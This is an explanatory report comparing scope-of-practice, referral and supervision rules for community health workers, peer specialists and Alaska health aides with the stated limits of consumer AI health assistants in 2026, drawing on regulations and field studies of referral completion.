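# What scope-of-practice rules for lay health workers imply for AI health assistants

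## What are lay health workers and AI health assistants?

Lay health workers are trained for specific health tasks but hold no professional health licence. Health systems use them to reach people who see doctors and nurses too rarely or never. Community health workers (CHWs) usually come from the community they serve. They teach people about health, link them to care and, in some countries, treat a few common illnesses. Peer specialists draw on their own experience of recovery to support others with mental illness or addiction.

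An AI health assistant is a conversational AI system that patients or the public use for health questions, whether its maker sells it for health or for general purposes. Hundreds of millions of people now use one every week. Like lay health workers, these systems give health help without a licence, but lay health workers follow written rules about what they may say and do, when they must refer a patient, and who oversees them. This report compares the two because similar rules might suit an AI system that talks to patients.

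### A household visit

Brazil's community health agents visit every home in their area once a month and keep a register of who lives there. In Bangladesh, village workers for BRAC, a large development organisation, collect sputum from people who may have tuberculosis and later watch them take their pills. *Community health workers at the dawn of a new era* (Glenton, Javadi and Perry, 2021) draws such examples from case studies of 29 national programmes. The workers' tasks vary so widely that no single visit is typical.

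For example, in a village where the CHW is allowed to treat sick children, she starts a home visit by recording any new baby, pregnancy or death in the register. If there is a new baby, she asks whether it has had its vaccines and tells the mother when the vaccinator next comes. If a three-year-old in the house has a fever, she first checks for danger signs, which are symptoms or findings that require her to refer the patient urgently, such as convulsions or being unable to drink. If she finds one, she sends the child to a health facility, whatever else she learns. If she finds none, she pricks the child's finger for a rapid malaria test and, if it is positive, gives the child medicine from her kit. She writes down what she did before going to the next house.

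This kind of work is called integrated community case management. Glenton and colleagues describe it as covering uncomplicated pneumonia, diarrhoea, malaria and undernutrition. Some programmes also have CHWs inject contraceptives or even place implants. In the United States, the job is less clinical. The American Public Health Association's definition, which many treat as the national one, covers outreach, community education, informal counselling, social support and advocacy, but does not mention treatment. It also requires closeness to the community, which CHWs themselves regard as the main source of their expertise.

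Training varies as much as the tasks do. Ethiopia trains its health extension workers for about a year, India's accredited social health activists begin with a little over three weeks, and Texas requires 160 hours for CHW certification. India has about a million accredited social health activists. The US Department of Labor counted roughly 59,000 CHWs in May 2020, but other estimates are closer to 100,000, partly because the job has many titles and some workers are volunteers.

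### A day in peer support

A peer specialist's work involves less equipment and more conversation. *Incorporating Peer Support Into Substance Use Disorder Treatment Services* (2023), from the US Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), describes the job in detail. A day put together from its lists might start with phone calls to people on a treatment programme's waiting list to see how they are holding up. The peer specialist then meets a man who entered the programme last week. They tell him something of their own recovery, though not the most painful parts so early on, and help him write a recovery plan with goals he picks himself. The two take the bus together to his first medical appointment. At a staff meeting after lunch, the peer specialist speaks up for him and reports what is going well and what is in his way. The peer specialist spends the last hour writing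 notes, which matter more when the programme bills Medicaid, the US public insurance scheme for people on low incomes.

The peer specialist did not assess, diagnose or treat the man's condition that day. That is the work of addiction counsellors and other clinicians, who have degrees, clinical training and licences. SAMHSA also warns peer specialists against some ordinary kindnesses, such as lending money, babysitting and cutting hair. The role can look like that of a sponsor in Alcoholics Anonymous, but a sponsor is always unpaid and has no supervisor, while a peer specialist has at least one. Some employers push peer specialists into clinical or clerical tasks, which can take them away from the people they are there to support.

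The sample job description in the same guide lists fairly typical entry requirements: a high-school diploma, at least two years of continuous recovery, and a state certificate within six months of starting. In its 2023 national model standards, SAMHSA recommended 40 to 60 hours of training plus supervised practice. Estimates from the late 2010s put the number of certified peer specialists in the United States at 25,000 to 30,000, and the number has probably grown since.

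### What a scope of practice contains

A scope of practice is the set of acts a type of health worker may perform and any conditions on those acts. For lay health workers, it has three parts.

The first is a limit on advice. Most scopes let the worker give general health information but restrict individualised medical advice, which means a diagnosis or treatment recommendation for a particular person. A CHW may explain to a group that high blood pressure often causes no symptoms and that people should not stop their tablets without asking. Telling one woman in the group that the tablets are making her dizzy and that she should halve the dose is individualised medical advice. Even so, the CHW with the malaria test can lawfully name a disease and hand over a drug, because someone with authority has decided in advance what she should do when the test is positive. In some systems a clinician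 does this through a standing order, which is advance written permission to carry out a defined act whenever stated conditions are met. In others the national programme writes the protocol.

The second part of a scope of practice is the set of duties to refer patients elsewhere. A worker who notices a danger sign and does nothing has failed in the job, even if all their advice was correct. Referral also covers routine matters, such as a question about a prescription that the worker may not answer but a pharmacist can. Referred patients may have no transport, no money or no wish to go, so researchers measure referral completion, the share of referred patients who reach the place they were sent to.

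The third part is supervision. Someone with more training reviews the work, answers questions and takes over cases the worker isn't qualified to handle. SAMHSA gives the example of a family peer specialist, who supports the relatives of people with addiction. When a relative asks for something beyond the specialist's training or certification, the supervisor steps in. Supervision often comes with delegation, in which a licensed professional assigns a task to an unlicensed person but remains responsible for it, and so has a reason to care how well it is done.

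A scope breach is an act outside the permitted scope. Over-refusal is the opposite mistake, in which a worker declines or refers a request that the scope allows them to handle. Over-refusal can look like caution, but a CHW serves families poorly if she sends every feverish child to a clinic half a day's walk away without running the test in her bag.

### Licensure, certification and payment

Governments can enforce a scope of practice in several ways, which differ in what happens to a person who ignores it. *Legal Considerations for Community Health Workers and their Employers*, from the Network for Public Health Law, describes those used in the United States. Suppose the act is teaching someone newly diagnosed with diabetes to check their blood sugar.

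Under licensure, the strictest arrangement, the state sets entry requirements for a profession, defines its scope of practice and bars everyone else from the acts within it. If a state reserved this kind of teaching for licensed nurses, a CHW who did it would break the law. Under certification, which is looser, the state or a private body it picks tests people against a standard and lets those who pass use a title such as "certified community health worker". Someone without the certificate may still teach the lesson but may not use the title. A certified worker may also have a written scope, but it describes what the worker is competent to do and doesn't bar others from doing it. Registration is looser still and may require only a listing and a background check.

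Payment conditions work differently, because they limit what an insurer will pay for rather than what a CHW may do. An insurer may pay for the lesson only if, say, a licensed professional supervises the CHW. A CHW without a supervisor may still teach, but the clinic will not be paid for it. Most health systems would then provide a supervisor, as the Network for Public Health Law expects. Minnesota's Medicaid programme pays for patient education by CHWs on these terms and also requires a certificate from an approved course. Accrediting bodies have similar influence, since a hospital that needs accreditation to get paid will hire the kind of worker its accreditor wants.

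As of 2020, no US state required a licence for CHW work, and 19 had voluntary statewide certification. Much of what CHWs may not do is still determined by licensing law, because states reserve diagnosis and prescribing for the licensed professions. Voluntary certification also tends to become a requirement in practice, as employers and funders begin to hire and pay only certified CHWs. CHWs have argued about certification for more than two decades. It makes the role clearer and gives funders confidence, but it also brings fees, language requirements and criminal-record checks, which can shut out the people best placed to do the work. For example, a former prisoner who would be an ideal CHW for people coming home from prison may be unable to get certified.

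### The AI health assistants of late 2026

Between late 2025 and the spring of 2026, most of the large American technology companies launched a consumer health assistant. OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health in January 2026, tested it with a limited group and released a reworked version across the United States in July. Adult users can connect medical records and data from Apple's health app, and ChatGPT can then compare a new lab result with earlier ones or summarise what has changed since the last appointment. Microsoft is previewing Copilot Health, a separate space within its Copilot chatbot, for American adults who subscribe to Microsoft 365. Amazon first offered its Health AI in the app of One Medical, its chain of clinics, then opened it to all US customers through its main website and shopping app in March 2026 (The Next Web, *Amazon’s Health AI is now open to all US customers*, 2026).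 Anthropic added health features to its chatbot, Claude, for paying US subscribers in January 2026.

In practice, health products are hard to separate from general chatbots. ChatGPT Health was at first a separate area that users had to open. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that, among people with access to it, more than 70% of health conversations took place elsewhere in ChatGPT. For example, someone planning dinner would mention an allergy and continue in the same conversation. A rule that applied only inside the health area would have missed most of these users' health conversations. OpenAI responded in July by making users' connected records available in any conversation.

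OpenAI says more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health-related questions each week, up from 230 million in January, as Fierce Healthcare noted in *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. In a separate report that month, which TechRadar covered in *OpenAI says 40 million people use ChatGPT for healthcare every day*, OpenAI gave a slightly lower weekly figure of 200 million, a quarter of all users at the time, and estimated that more than 5% of all prompts concerned health. Microsoft AI's *Health Check* reports that the company's consumer products, including Copilot and the search engine Bing, handle over 50 million health questions a day. These are the companies' own numbers, and they cover much besides illness, with OpenAI's examples ranging from lab results to building a healthier routine.

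In medical device law, a product's intended purpose, meaning what the manufacturer says it is for, largely decides whether and how the law regulates it. The companies word this purpose carefully. In its *Service terms* dated 13 November 2026, OpenAI says that it does not intend its services for diagnosing or treating any illness, and it leaves users responsible for obeying the law if they use the services in a medical setting. Separate terms cover ChatGPT for Healthcare, the version for health organisations. Under those terms, users must exercise their own professional judgement and may not use the product to analyse medical images or heart traces. When OpenAI first announced the consumer product, in *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, it said the product was meant to support medical care, not replace it.

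Microsoft takes nearly the same position. Copilot Health is "not intended to diagnose or treat medical conditions", according to Microsoft's *About Copilot Health*, but to help people prepare for better conversations with their doctors. Amazon labels its assistant's conversations with a warning that the answers do not replace a provider's advice. Amazon also told Healthcare Dive that the assistant recommends an in-person visit to a patient with recurring urinary tract infections and sends complicated drug and supplement questions to a clinician, which is closer to a duty to refer. In January, Anthropic's usage policy required a qualified professional to review medical guidance before it went out or became final, as Dataconomy reported in *No waitlist Claude Health arrives for U.S. Pro and Max users* (2026). Anthropic has since updated the policy, and the current *Usage Policy* includes requirements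 for uses that carry a higher risk of harm to individuals.

Some of these statements fit poorly with what the products offer. Microsoft disclaims diagnosis on the same page where it invites people to talk through "what your symptoms might mean". A person who asks that wants something close to a diagnosis, but the page doesn't list which answers Copilot Health may give and which it must leave to a doctor. Such a list would be a behavioural scope, a written statement of what an AI health assistant may do, must not do and must hand over, precise enough that someone can check the assistant's conversations against it.

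### Why people compare the two

CHW programmes developed where clinicians were scarce, and Glenton and colleagues list poor access to basic services and a shortage of health workers among the reasons interest in them persists. AI companies describe their market in similar terms. Microsoft AI presents its tools as help at any hour for people who find care hard to get. Ashley Alexander, who runs health products at OpenAI, told reporters in July that many people lack good or timely care and that the average American doctor's appointment lasts under 15 minutes, according to Fierce Healthcare. OpenAI has an obvious interest in saying so, but the need is real. A mother in a village without a clinic and a man reading his blood results at midnight both want to know whether to worry and what to do next, and the lay health worker or AI assistant they can reach has no licence.

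## How do the rules say what a lay health worker may do?

Suppose a client tells a lay health worker, "My blood pressure pill makes me dizzy. Should I stop taking it?" The dizziness may pass in a week or two, or it may mean the dose is too high. If he stops, his blood pressure may climb again. The worker has no licence and did not prescribe the pill. What she may tell him depends on how her scope of practice is written, and drafters have taken very different approaches.

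### A list of roles and a bar on licensed acts

The Massachusetts Board of Certification of Community Health Workers' *272 CMR 3.00*, in force since June 2018, sets out the scope of practice for certified community health workers (CHWs) in half a page. It lists their roles: health education and outreach, bridging between communities and services, helping people get the services they need, advocacy, and "direct services" such as social support, care coordination and health screenings. It excludes any act that requires a licence or registration from a professional licensing board.

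The list gives employers and clients a fair picture of the job, but nearly all the limits come from the exclusion. To apply it, a CHW has to know which tasks the state reserves for doctors, nurses and pharmacists, and the regulation doesn't list those tasks. Some of the listed roles are also narrower than they look. For example, "informal counseling" means counseling on access to services, so it covers how to get care but not what the care should be.

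A Massachusetts CHW can explain to the dizzy client, as health education, that blood pressure medicines can cause dizziness and that people should talk to the prescriber before they stop taking them. Screening probably covers taking his blood pressure, and helping people get services certainly covers phoning the clinic with him. Telling him to stop or keep taking his medicine is a treatment recommendation, and she has to work out for herself that this is the work of a licensed profession.

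Education can be hard to distinguish from advice, even when a CHW uses only printed health information. A Los Angeles County handout on blood pressure medicines advises patients with mild side effects to keep taking their medicine for a few weeks, because many side effects improve, and to ask their doctor about trying a different one. A CHW who gives a client that page is passing on general information. If the client asks about his own side effects and she reads him the same line in answer, she has decided that his symptoms are mild and recommended that he continue. The Massachusetts text does not settle whether that is education or advice.

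The board can widen this scope without new legislation, because the last item on the list lets it add roles that emerge as CHW practice develops. It can't add an act that requires another profession's licence, because the exclusion would still apply. The scope therefore also grows or shrinks when the state changes which acts it reserves for other professions. For example, CHWs could take up an act as soon as the state stopped reserving it for nurses.

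### Delegation with conditions on the task

In Ohio the state nursing board certifies CHWs. Under the Ohio Administrative Code's *Community Health Workers* chapter, a CHW can do work such as education, home visits and referrals without a nurse, but she may perform a nursing task only if a registered nurse delegates it to her and supervises her while she does it. A CHW who performs a nursing task outside these rules is engaging in the unauthorised practice of nursing, and the board can suspend or revoke her certificate for exceeding what the rules permit.

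Ohio's drafters put most of their effort into describing the task. Before delegating, the nurse must determine that all of these conditions hold:

- The task requires no judgement from the CHW based on nursing knowledge and expertise.
- Its results are reasonably predictable.
- The CHW can do it safely by following exact, unchanging directions.
- It doesn't call for complex observations or critical decisions.
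- The nurse won't have to keep repeating nursing assessments.
- Doing it wrongly would have minimal consequences and would not threaten life.

The nurse must also check that the task suits this CHW's training, name the person who will receive it, evaluate how stable that person's condition is, and set a period during which the CHW may do the task. The CHW may not pass the task on. No nurse may delegate giving medicines, however simple the medicine.

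These conditions still require judgement. Two nurses could disagree about what counts as "complex", or about whether a misread blood pressure has "minimal" consequences. In Ohio, a licensed nurse who is accountable for the delegation makes that judgement before the visit, whereas in Massachusetts the CHW makes it alone while the client waits for a reply.

A nurse might well delegate the dizzy client's weekly blood pressure readings for the next two months, but could not delegate the answer to his question, which fails the first condition on the list. Ohio's rules still require the CHW to consult the supervising nurse promptly when she identifies anything that may be harming a patient's health, which includes his dizziness. If she came to take a reading and finds that his condition has changed, she must clarify the directions with the nurse. If he has already thrown the pills away, she must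 document and report his refusal to follow the care plan and consult the nurse about it.

A CHW owes all of these duties to a supervising nurse. A CHW who does only outreach and education does not need a supervising nurse, and if someone asks her the same question, the chapter gives her little more guidance than the Massachusetts regulation would.

In Ohio, a nurse can delegate a new task to a community health worker (CHW) immediately, without a board meeting, provided the task meets the conditions. The permission covers only the patient she named and the period she set. The ban on CHWs giving medicines is in a statute, so only the legislature can lift it.

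### A clinical manual with standing orders

Alaska's community health aides routinely do work that Ohio forbids. They give antibiotic injections and supply medicines from their own village pharmacies, according to *Evolution of community health workers*. The aides work in about 170 rural villages and, as the National Academy for State Health Policy (NASHP) points out, are a separate occupation from CHWs. A federal statute, 25 USC 1616l, requires the government to maintain the aide programme, train Alaska Natives as health aides and provide for teleconferencing in village clinics.

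The Community Health Aide Manual (CHAM) outlines what a health aide in Alaska may do. The Yukon-Kuskokwim Health Corporation (YKHC), a tribal health organisation with 161 health aide posts in western Alaska, describes the arrangement in *Community Health Aide Training*. Recruits need eighth-grade reading and maths, then take four training sessions of four to five weeks each, usually spread over about two years. From then on they use the manual in every patient encounter. Hensel (2020) describes the steps in *CHAP Updates*. The aide finds the section for the patient's problem, which guides her through the history and examination to an assessment. She then follows the plan for that assessment, including what to report.

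YKHC issues standing orders for certain assessments, depending on the aide's level of training, that let her treat a patient without first reporting to a distant provider. Some regional permissions are narrower. Under YKHC's *Regional Guidelines for CHA/Ps*, an aide may put fluoride varnish on a patient's teeth every three months without calling anyone. She must also teach patients over two, or presumably their parents, about brushing and flossing, teach the families of younger children about early cavities, and document everything. A supervisor could check a patient's record against that rule in a minute or two, but could not check "culturally appropriate health education" as quickly.

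An aide who hears the pill question starts a clinical visit. She takes the history, examines the client, makes an assessment and looks at the plan. If her standing orders cover that assessment, she can act on it. Otherwise she reports to a provider, often by video or with photographs, and gives the client the provider's decision about the pill. Either way, the client may leave the clinic with an answer, which neither the Massachusetts nor the Ohio rules make likely.

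The aide still has to examine him properly and recognise what she finds. If she starts from the wrong section, she could faithfully follow the wrong plan. Outsiders also have trouble checking her work, because YKHC restricts the electronic manual to staff directly involved with health aides. The Indian Health Service, the federal agency responsible for the programme, says that aides make assessments, not diagnoses, and that their dispensing is "non-prescriptive". But a comparison chart in James Bell Associates' *Mid-Level Healthcare Provider Scope-of-Practice by State* lists them as able to "prescribe and dispense" under standing orders. Both describe an aide handing over a drug on authority that a clinician gave in advance.

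YKHC's *Villages without health aides* (2023) lists what other people CAN and CANNOT do when a village has no health aide. An office assistant CAN check vital signs and give over-the-counter medicines or the patient's own medicines, but CANNOT give prescription medicines. A former health aide CAN do whatever her old level of training allowed, but CANNOT touch controlled substances. Someone alone in a clinic with a sick neighbour can follow the list without being trained to read it. However, it covers only physical tasks. For example, it allows an office assistant to give a dizzy patient his own pill, but doesn't cover whether she may suggest that he skip it.

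Leaving a common complaint out of a manual doesn't necessarily stop workers from treating it, and those who do treat it have no instructions. In Nigeria, a document called the Standing Order legally defines a CHW's scope, so the term there means something closer to the CHAM than to one clinician's instruction. In *The organisation of primary health care service delivery for non-communicable diseases*, one CHW told researchers that nothing in the document told CHWs to treat high blood pressure, and explained that "most of this our standing order, they will say refer". Many CHWs prescribed and dispensed medicines for long-term conditions anyway, without a guideline or specific training.

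Alaska can widen a scope by revising the manual, issuing a new standing order or training an aide to the next level. Other regions are now copying the model. In the north-west of the country, the Portland Area CHAP Certification Board's *Standards and Procedures* (2022) sets out prerequisites, supervision, training and competencies separately for individual dental procedures, such as sealants and silver fluoride treatment, so the board can add one procedure without revising the others. Anyone who proposes a change must give a reason on the board's *Portland Area Standards and Procedures (PASP) Amendment Form* (2025). The Indian Health Service is still developing a national version of the manual, and the Alaska edition serves in the meantime.

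### Tasks graded by evidence

In 2012, the World Health Organization (WHO) was advising many governments at once on which maternal and newborn tasks to give to CHWs, and nobody knew how well CHWs would do many of those tasks. Its OptimizeMNH guidance sorts the tasks by how far the evidence supports giving them to CHWs. These examples come from the list as reproduced by Glenton and colleagues.

| WHO's position | Examples of tasks |
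|---|---|
| Recommended | Promoting antenatal care, breastfeeding and immunisation; giving misoprostol to prevent heavy bleeding after birth; supporting a woman through labour alongside a skilled birth attendant |
| Recommended only with monitoring and evaluation | Distributing supplements such as calcium or iron to pregnant women; preventive malaria treatment in pregnancy; injectable contraceptives |
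| Recommended only in rigorous research | Giving misoprostol to treat heavy bleeding after birth; low-dose aspirin for women at high risk of pre-eclampsia; resuscitating newborns; inserting and removing contraceptive implants |
| Not recommended | Inserting and removing intrauterine devices |

The list specifies the purpose of an act as well as the act itself, so misoprostol appears twice. WHO accepted CHWs giving it to prevent bleeding but wanted research before they used it to treat bleeding. A likely reason is that a CHW can give a preventive dose after every home birth without diagnosing anything, whereas treatment requires her to recognise a haemorrhage and judge how bad it is. A scope that permitted "giving misoprostol" without stating the purpose would not have distinguished these uses.

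The most unusual part of WHO's design is the two middle grades, which let a government start a task on condition that it measures what happens. In Massachusetts, a CHW either may do a task or may not. WHO put many of the curative tasks in these middle grades because the evidence on them had gaps. The list is advice rather than law, and some countries go further. Ethiopia's health extension workers, for instance, routinely provide longer-acting contraceptives.

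The list covers only mothers and newborns, so it leaves out high blood pressure, but Glenton and colleagues suggest that others could draw up similar lists for other areas of CHW work. A planner who did so would have to treat the pill question as two separate tasks. Urging the client to go back to his clinic is close to the promotion of care-seeking that WHO recommends for pregnant women. Advising him on whether to stop the pill is a treatment decision, which the planner would want to test in a study first. A graded list doesn't help the CHW at the client's kitchen table, because it is meant for programme designers, who still have to turn it into a protocol or a manual.

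In principle, a graded scope can widen when a programme pilots a task and measures the results, because WHO can then move the task up. In practice, communities also press for a wider scope. Where other care is scarce, people bring CHWs problems they have no training for, and some CHWs find it frustrating to offer only advice when neighbours want medicine. When Nicaragua added curative tasks, CHWs became more motivated and their communities respected them more. Glenton and colleagues warn that adding such tasks can also leave CHWs to take the blame if something goes wrong.

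### Peer specialists

Peer specialists work mainly by drawing on their own history, and nobody can write a standing order for that. This may be why the national standards for peer specialists give so little detail. Awadalla, del Vecchio and colleagues (2023), in *National Model Standards for Peer Support Certification*, written for SAMHSA, describe peer support as "a wide range of nonclinical activities" but don't list prohibited acts. They recommend that each state have a committee of certified peers write or revise a code of ethics, and that every applicant sign it. They say the code should set out the role's scope and responsibilities and include rules on boundaries, conflicts of interest and confidentiality.

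Much like the Massachusetts exclusion, the term "nonclinical" relies on a limit defined elsewhere, but it is vaguer because the exclusion refers to licensing statutes, which have a text to consult. States and counties supply the details.

The Orange County Health Care Agency's *Peer Support Services Practice Guideline* (2026), from California, defines the scope for clients of Medi-Cal, the state's Medicaid programme, as skill-building groups, encouragement to take part in treatment, and structured non-clinical activities that support recovery. It also includes a table of what peer specialists should and should not do. They should serve as role models, help with goals and connect people to services. They should not act as a sponsor, therapist or clinician, assess, diagnose or treat anyone, or influence people towards medication or treatment they do not want. The county uses SAMHSA's term "peer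 drift" for a peer specialist moving outside the role, for example by handling medications or overseeing urine drug screens.

The table is easy to teach, but it doesn't fully match the county's list of expected skills. The table says peer specialists don't assess, while the list has them "assess individuals for behavior that may result in harm to self or others". The table presumably means clinical assessment, and the list presumably means noticing that someone is in danger. A sensible peer specialist will manage, and the county describes the guideline as aspirational and not meant to override professional judgement. But anyone checking a peer specialist's conduct against the guideline would have to supply that distinction themselves, because the wording uses "assess" for both.

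A peer specialist who hears the pill question may not assess the dizziness. They can help the client write down what he wants to ask, go to the appointment with him and back him up if he finds it hard to complain to a doctor. It is less clear what they should do if he leans towards stopping the pill. The county counts encouraging people to comply with professional advice as a sign of peer drift, and it wants peer specialists to support people in making their own choices and taking calculated risks in their recovery. This approach grew out of mental health care, where many people have had treatment pressed on them. For a blood pressure pill, it is in tension with the CHW's standard advice that nobody should stop without asking.

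The county's code of ethics helps resolve this by requiring peer specialists to tell people about their options and then respect what they decide. A peer specialist can therefore tell the client that stopping carries risks without pressing him to continue. However, the ban on influence covers pushing someone towards a medicine but not away from one, so any rule against talking the client out of his pill would have to come from the ban on treating people.

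California lets certified peer specialists widen their role through extra training, with specialisations in crisis care, support for parents and families, and work with people who are homeless or involved with the justice system. The codes of ethics can also change, and SAMHSA recommends that certified peers make those changes.

### One's own medicine and someone else's

Suppose the peer specialist also has high blood pressure and remembers being dizzy. The Orange County guideline has no explicit rule about describing one's own medicine, but several parts of the code of ethics are relevant. Under the code, peer specialists share their experience to give hope, and they keep the focus on the person they are helping. They recognise that other people's recoveries may look very different from their own, and they don't present themselves as experts in things they don't know well enough.

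Together, these amount to a workable rule that a peer specialist may describe their own experience, including what they took and how it felt, but may not use it to make a prediction or recommendation for the client. "I was dizzy for two weeks on mine, so I rang the clinic and the doctor changed the dose" is experience, and it also shows the client something he could do. "Yours will wear off too" is a prediction about his body. "Take half, it worked for me" is individualised medical advice, even if it did work for the speaker.

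A harder case is a peer specialist saying "I stopped mine and felt much better" to a man who has just asked whether to stop taking a drug. The sentence is pure testimony, so a rule based only on wording would allow it. In this conversation, though, it works as advice, and he may well act on it that evening. Judging it requires knowing what he asked and what he is likely to do next. The requirement that a story benefit the listener does cover this case, since he gains nothing from a story that encourages him to drop a drug without talking to anyone. A supervisor who read only the peer specialist's notes would not see the problem, because the entry might be just "shared own experience".

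Allowing only stories in which the medicine worked would be an overcorrection. Awadalla and colleagues recommend that states not require peer specialists to have followed any particular path to recovery, and some paths don't involve medication. The Orange County code also calls for honest and direct communication. Peer specialists who may mention only the medicines that helped are no longer offering their own experience, and clients who have had bad experiences with medicines will notice. If the client asks directly, a peer specialist who stopped taking medication can say so, explain whether a doctor was involved, add that the client's case may be different, and offer to call the clinic with the client now.

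## When must a lay health worker refer, and does the patient arrive?

A lay health worker can keep to a limit on advice by herself, but a referral also depends on the family and the clinic. She has to recognise that the patient needs one, the family has to make the journey, and the clinic has to have the staff and medicines to help. Most of what researchers know about these steps comes from programmes in which CHWs treat sick children. These programmes have unusually exact referral rules, and several research teams have followed the children afterwards.

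### The protocol for a sick child

A CHW who tests and treats a feverish child on a home visit is following integrated community case management (iCCM), a protocol for children aged two months to five years. WHO and UNICEF wrote the general version, and each country adapts it. *Testing a simplified tool and training package* (Langston, Wittcoff and colleagues, 2019) lists the 18 signs that require referral in the version used in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC).

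| How the CHW finds the sign | Signs that require referral |
|---|---|
| Asking how long | Cough for 14 days or more; diarrhoea for 14 days or more; fever for 7 days or more |
| Asking what has happened | Convulsions; vomiting everything; unable to drink or breastfeed; blood in the stool; frequent illness; earlier treatment that failed |
| Looking | Unconscious or lethargic; very weak; chest pulling inwards with each breath; pale palms; swelling; severe wasting; diarrhoea with dehydration; fever with a rash all over |
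| Measuring | A red reading on the upper-arm strap, from six months of age |

The strap reads red below 115 millimetres, which indicates severe malnutrition. A CHW may treat fast breathing, so it isn't on the list. WHO's cut-off is 50 breaths a minute for a child under one year and 40 for an older child. A child with a cough who breathes at least that fast and has no danger sign counts as having pneumonia and gets an antibiotic.

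Suppose a volunteer in the DRC sees an 18-month-old girl who has had a fever and a cough for two days. He asks her mother whether she has had convulsions, whether she can drink and keep anything down, and whether she has diarrhoea. He looks at her chest, palms and feet and puts the strap around her arm. He finds no danger sign, so he may treat her. He counts 44 breaths a minute, which is fast for her age, and her malaria test is positive. He gives her the first doses of amoxicillin and a malaria medicine, shows her mother how to give the rest, and asks to see her again in three days, or at once if a danger sign appears.

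If the girl had had a convulsion that morning, the health worker would have had to refer her whatever her test and breath count showed. He would have given any treatment due before the journey, ticked the convulsion on a referral note and sent her to the health centre. If she had instead been ten months old, 44 breaths a minute would have been normal and she would have got no antibiotic.

The cut-offs are exact, but CHWs often miscount breaths. When Langston and colleagues compared CHWs' counts with a clinician's, only about half came within three breaths. A CHW could easily have recorded the girl's 44 breaths as 39.

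### Do workers refer when they should?

*Management of children with danger signs in integrated community case management care* (Matte, Ntaro and colleagues, 2023) uses CHWs' registers from Bugoye, a mountainous part of western Uganda. Between 2014 and 2018, the CHWs recorded danger signs in 229 of 18,430 visits and referred 177 of those children (77%). Children whose only complaint was a cough or fast breathing were referred least often (6 of 15). Some children also needed a dose of medicine before the journey, and counting that dose lowered the share who received everything they were due to 53%.

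Registers leave out any danger sign the community health worker didn't notice, so they probably make workers' performance look better than it is. But they can also undercount referrals, since a tired volunteer may refer a child and forget to tick the box.

*Integrated Community Case Management of Childhood Illness in Ethiopia* (Miller, Amouzou and colleagues, 2014) avoided both problems. An observer sat in on consultations with 257 sick children, and a second health professional then re-examined each child. Ethiopia's health extension workers treated 79% of diarrhoea cases and 72% of pneumonia cases correctly, but they referred only 54% of the children who needed it. They checked only 62% of children for all four general danger signs, so some workers missed the reason to refer. The researchers suggest that others doubted the family would go and preferred to treat the child themselves.

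Workers also seem to follow some referral rules much less consistently than others. The Bugoye programme told CHWs to refer any child with a fever and a negative malaria test, because something else must be causing the fever. *Quality of care in integrated community case management services in Bugoye, Uganda* (Miller, English and colleagues, 2018) reports on 25 visits drawn at random from each of 23 workers' registers. The workers had sent all 11 children with recorded danger signs to the health centre, but only 44 of the 101 children with a negative test had received the correct care. Nearly all the others had not been referred. The same workers gave the right treatment to at least 94% of children with malaria, pneumonia or diarrhoea.

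The negative-test rule is demanding for CHWs and families. Over two years the 23 workers recorded 1,023 negative tests but only 90 children with danger signs, so the rule required about eleven times as many journeys as the danger signs did. Many of the children who tested negative would have had a cold. A CHW who has watched dozens of them recover at home has some reason to think the next one will too, although she cannot tell which child has something worse. In the DRC, a CHW could give paracetamol at home to a child with a negative test and no other problem, but doing so in Bugoye would break the rules.

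Better tools can help. The DRC's health ministry had given its volunteers seven forms and registers, including an 89-item sick-child form. The International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, cut the seven to four and replaced the sick-child form with laminated picture cards. Langston and colleagues then watched 74 volunteers using the old set and 78 using the new one, each with one sick child. Both groups trained for six days, but the second could spend more of that time practising on cases.

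With the new set, 63% of volunteers checked for every relevant danger sign, up from 26%. Volunteers with the new set referred 20 of the 23 children with a danger sign, while those with the old set referred 7 of 14. Time spent on paperwork fell from 13 minutes to under a minute.

The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the tools at random. The volunteers with the new tools were younger and better educated, and after adjusting for those differences, the range of possible effects on referral is very wide. Still, it is plausible that volunteers miss fewer danger signs when they aren't also filling in 89 boxes, and the ministry adopted the new tools nationally.

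### Do families go?

A CHW who tells a mother to take her child to the health centre may never learn whether they went. The same is true of an AI health assistant that correctly tells someone to go to hospital.

The most discouraging figures come from two trials in Rukungiri, south-western Uganda, one in an area with a lot of malaria and the other in an area with little. CHWs there referred 3,950 children over 18 months. In *Caregivers’ compliance with referral advice*, Lal, Ndyomugenyi and colleagues (2018) could trace only 9.3% of those from the high-malaria area and 9.9% of those from the low-malaria area to a public health centre. Among children in the high-malaria area with severe signs such as convulsions, they could trace 15%.

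Results were very different in Bugoye, also in Uganda. In 2017 its CHWs sent a text message to programme staff whenever they referred a child, and a researcher visited the family two or three weeks later. *Completion of community health worker initiated patient referrals* (Jarolimova, Baguma and colleagues, 2018) reports that of 136 families, 75% had taken the child to the local public health centre and 89% had sought care somewhere. Completion rates in the earlier studies it cites range from 1.5% in Sierra Leone to 93% in another Ugandan programme.

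Part of the gap between Rukungiri and Bugoye comes from how researchers counted. In Rukungiri, a child counted as having arrived only if the CHW's paper form reached a public health centre. Some families refused the form, and others may have left it at home or gone to a private clinic. The Bugoye team asked families directly, but it also found 92 of the 102 reported visits in the health centre's registers. Counting only those 92 visits, referral completion was still 68%, so the difference in counting methods is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

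The reasons for referral probably explain more. In the Rukungiri area with more malaria, about nine in ten referred children had a negative malaria test. Their mothers had to travel because the test had found no malaria, often with a child who didn't look very ill. Treatment can also give families less reason to go. In the area with less malaria, only 4.6% of families went if the CHW had given the child malaria tablets, compared with 10.7% if she hadn't. Families may have thought the tablets were enough, even when the CHW had referred the child for something else.

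The link between distance and attendance varied by place. In the area with more malaria, 12% of families within 2.5 kilometres of a health centre went, but none of the 72 who lived more than 5 kilometres away did. In the other area, those who lived furthest away were the most likely to go, perhaps because a private hospital there ran an insurance scheme. Families in both areas were less likely to go at weekends. In Bugoye, the village with the lowest completion rate (33%) was one of the nearest to the health centre. It is on the main road, which leads in the other direction to a larger town with a private clinic.

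Families also weigh what they will find when they arrive. Some in Bugoye expected the health centre to be out of medicine or closed for a holiday. *Community referral system influencing caregiver health-seeking for childhood pneumonia in Endebess sub-county* reports that 41 of 112 referred caregivers in Kenya complained of long queues, and that half the community volunteers said referred families got no priority unless a volunteer came with them. A mother who has lost a day's work to a queue may well ignore the next referral.

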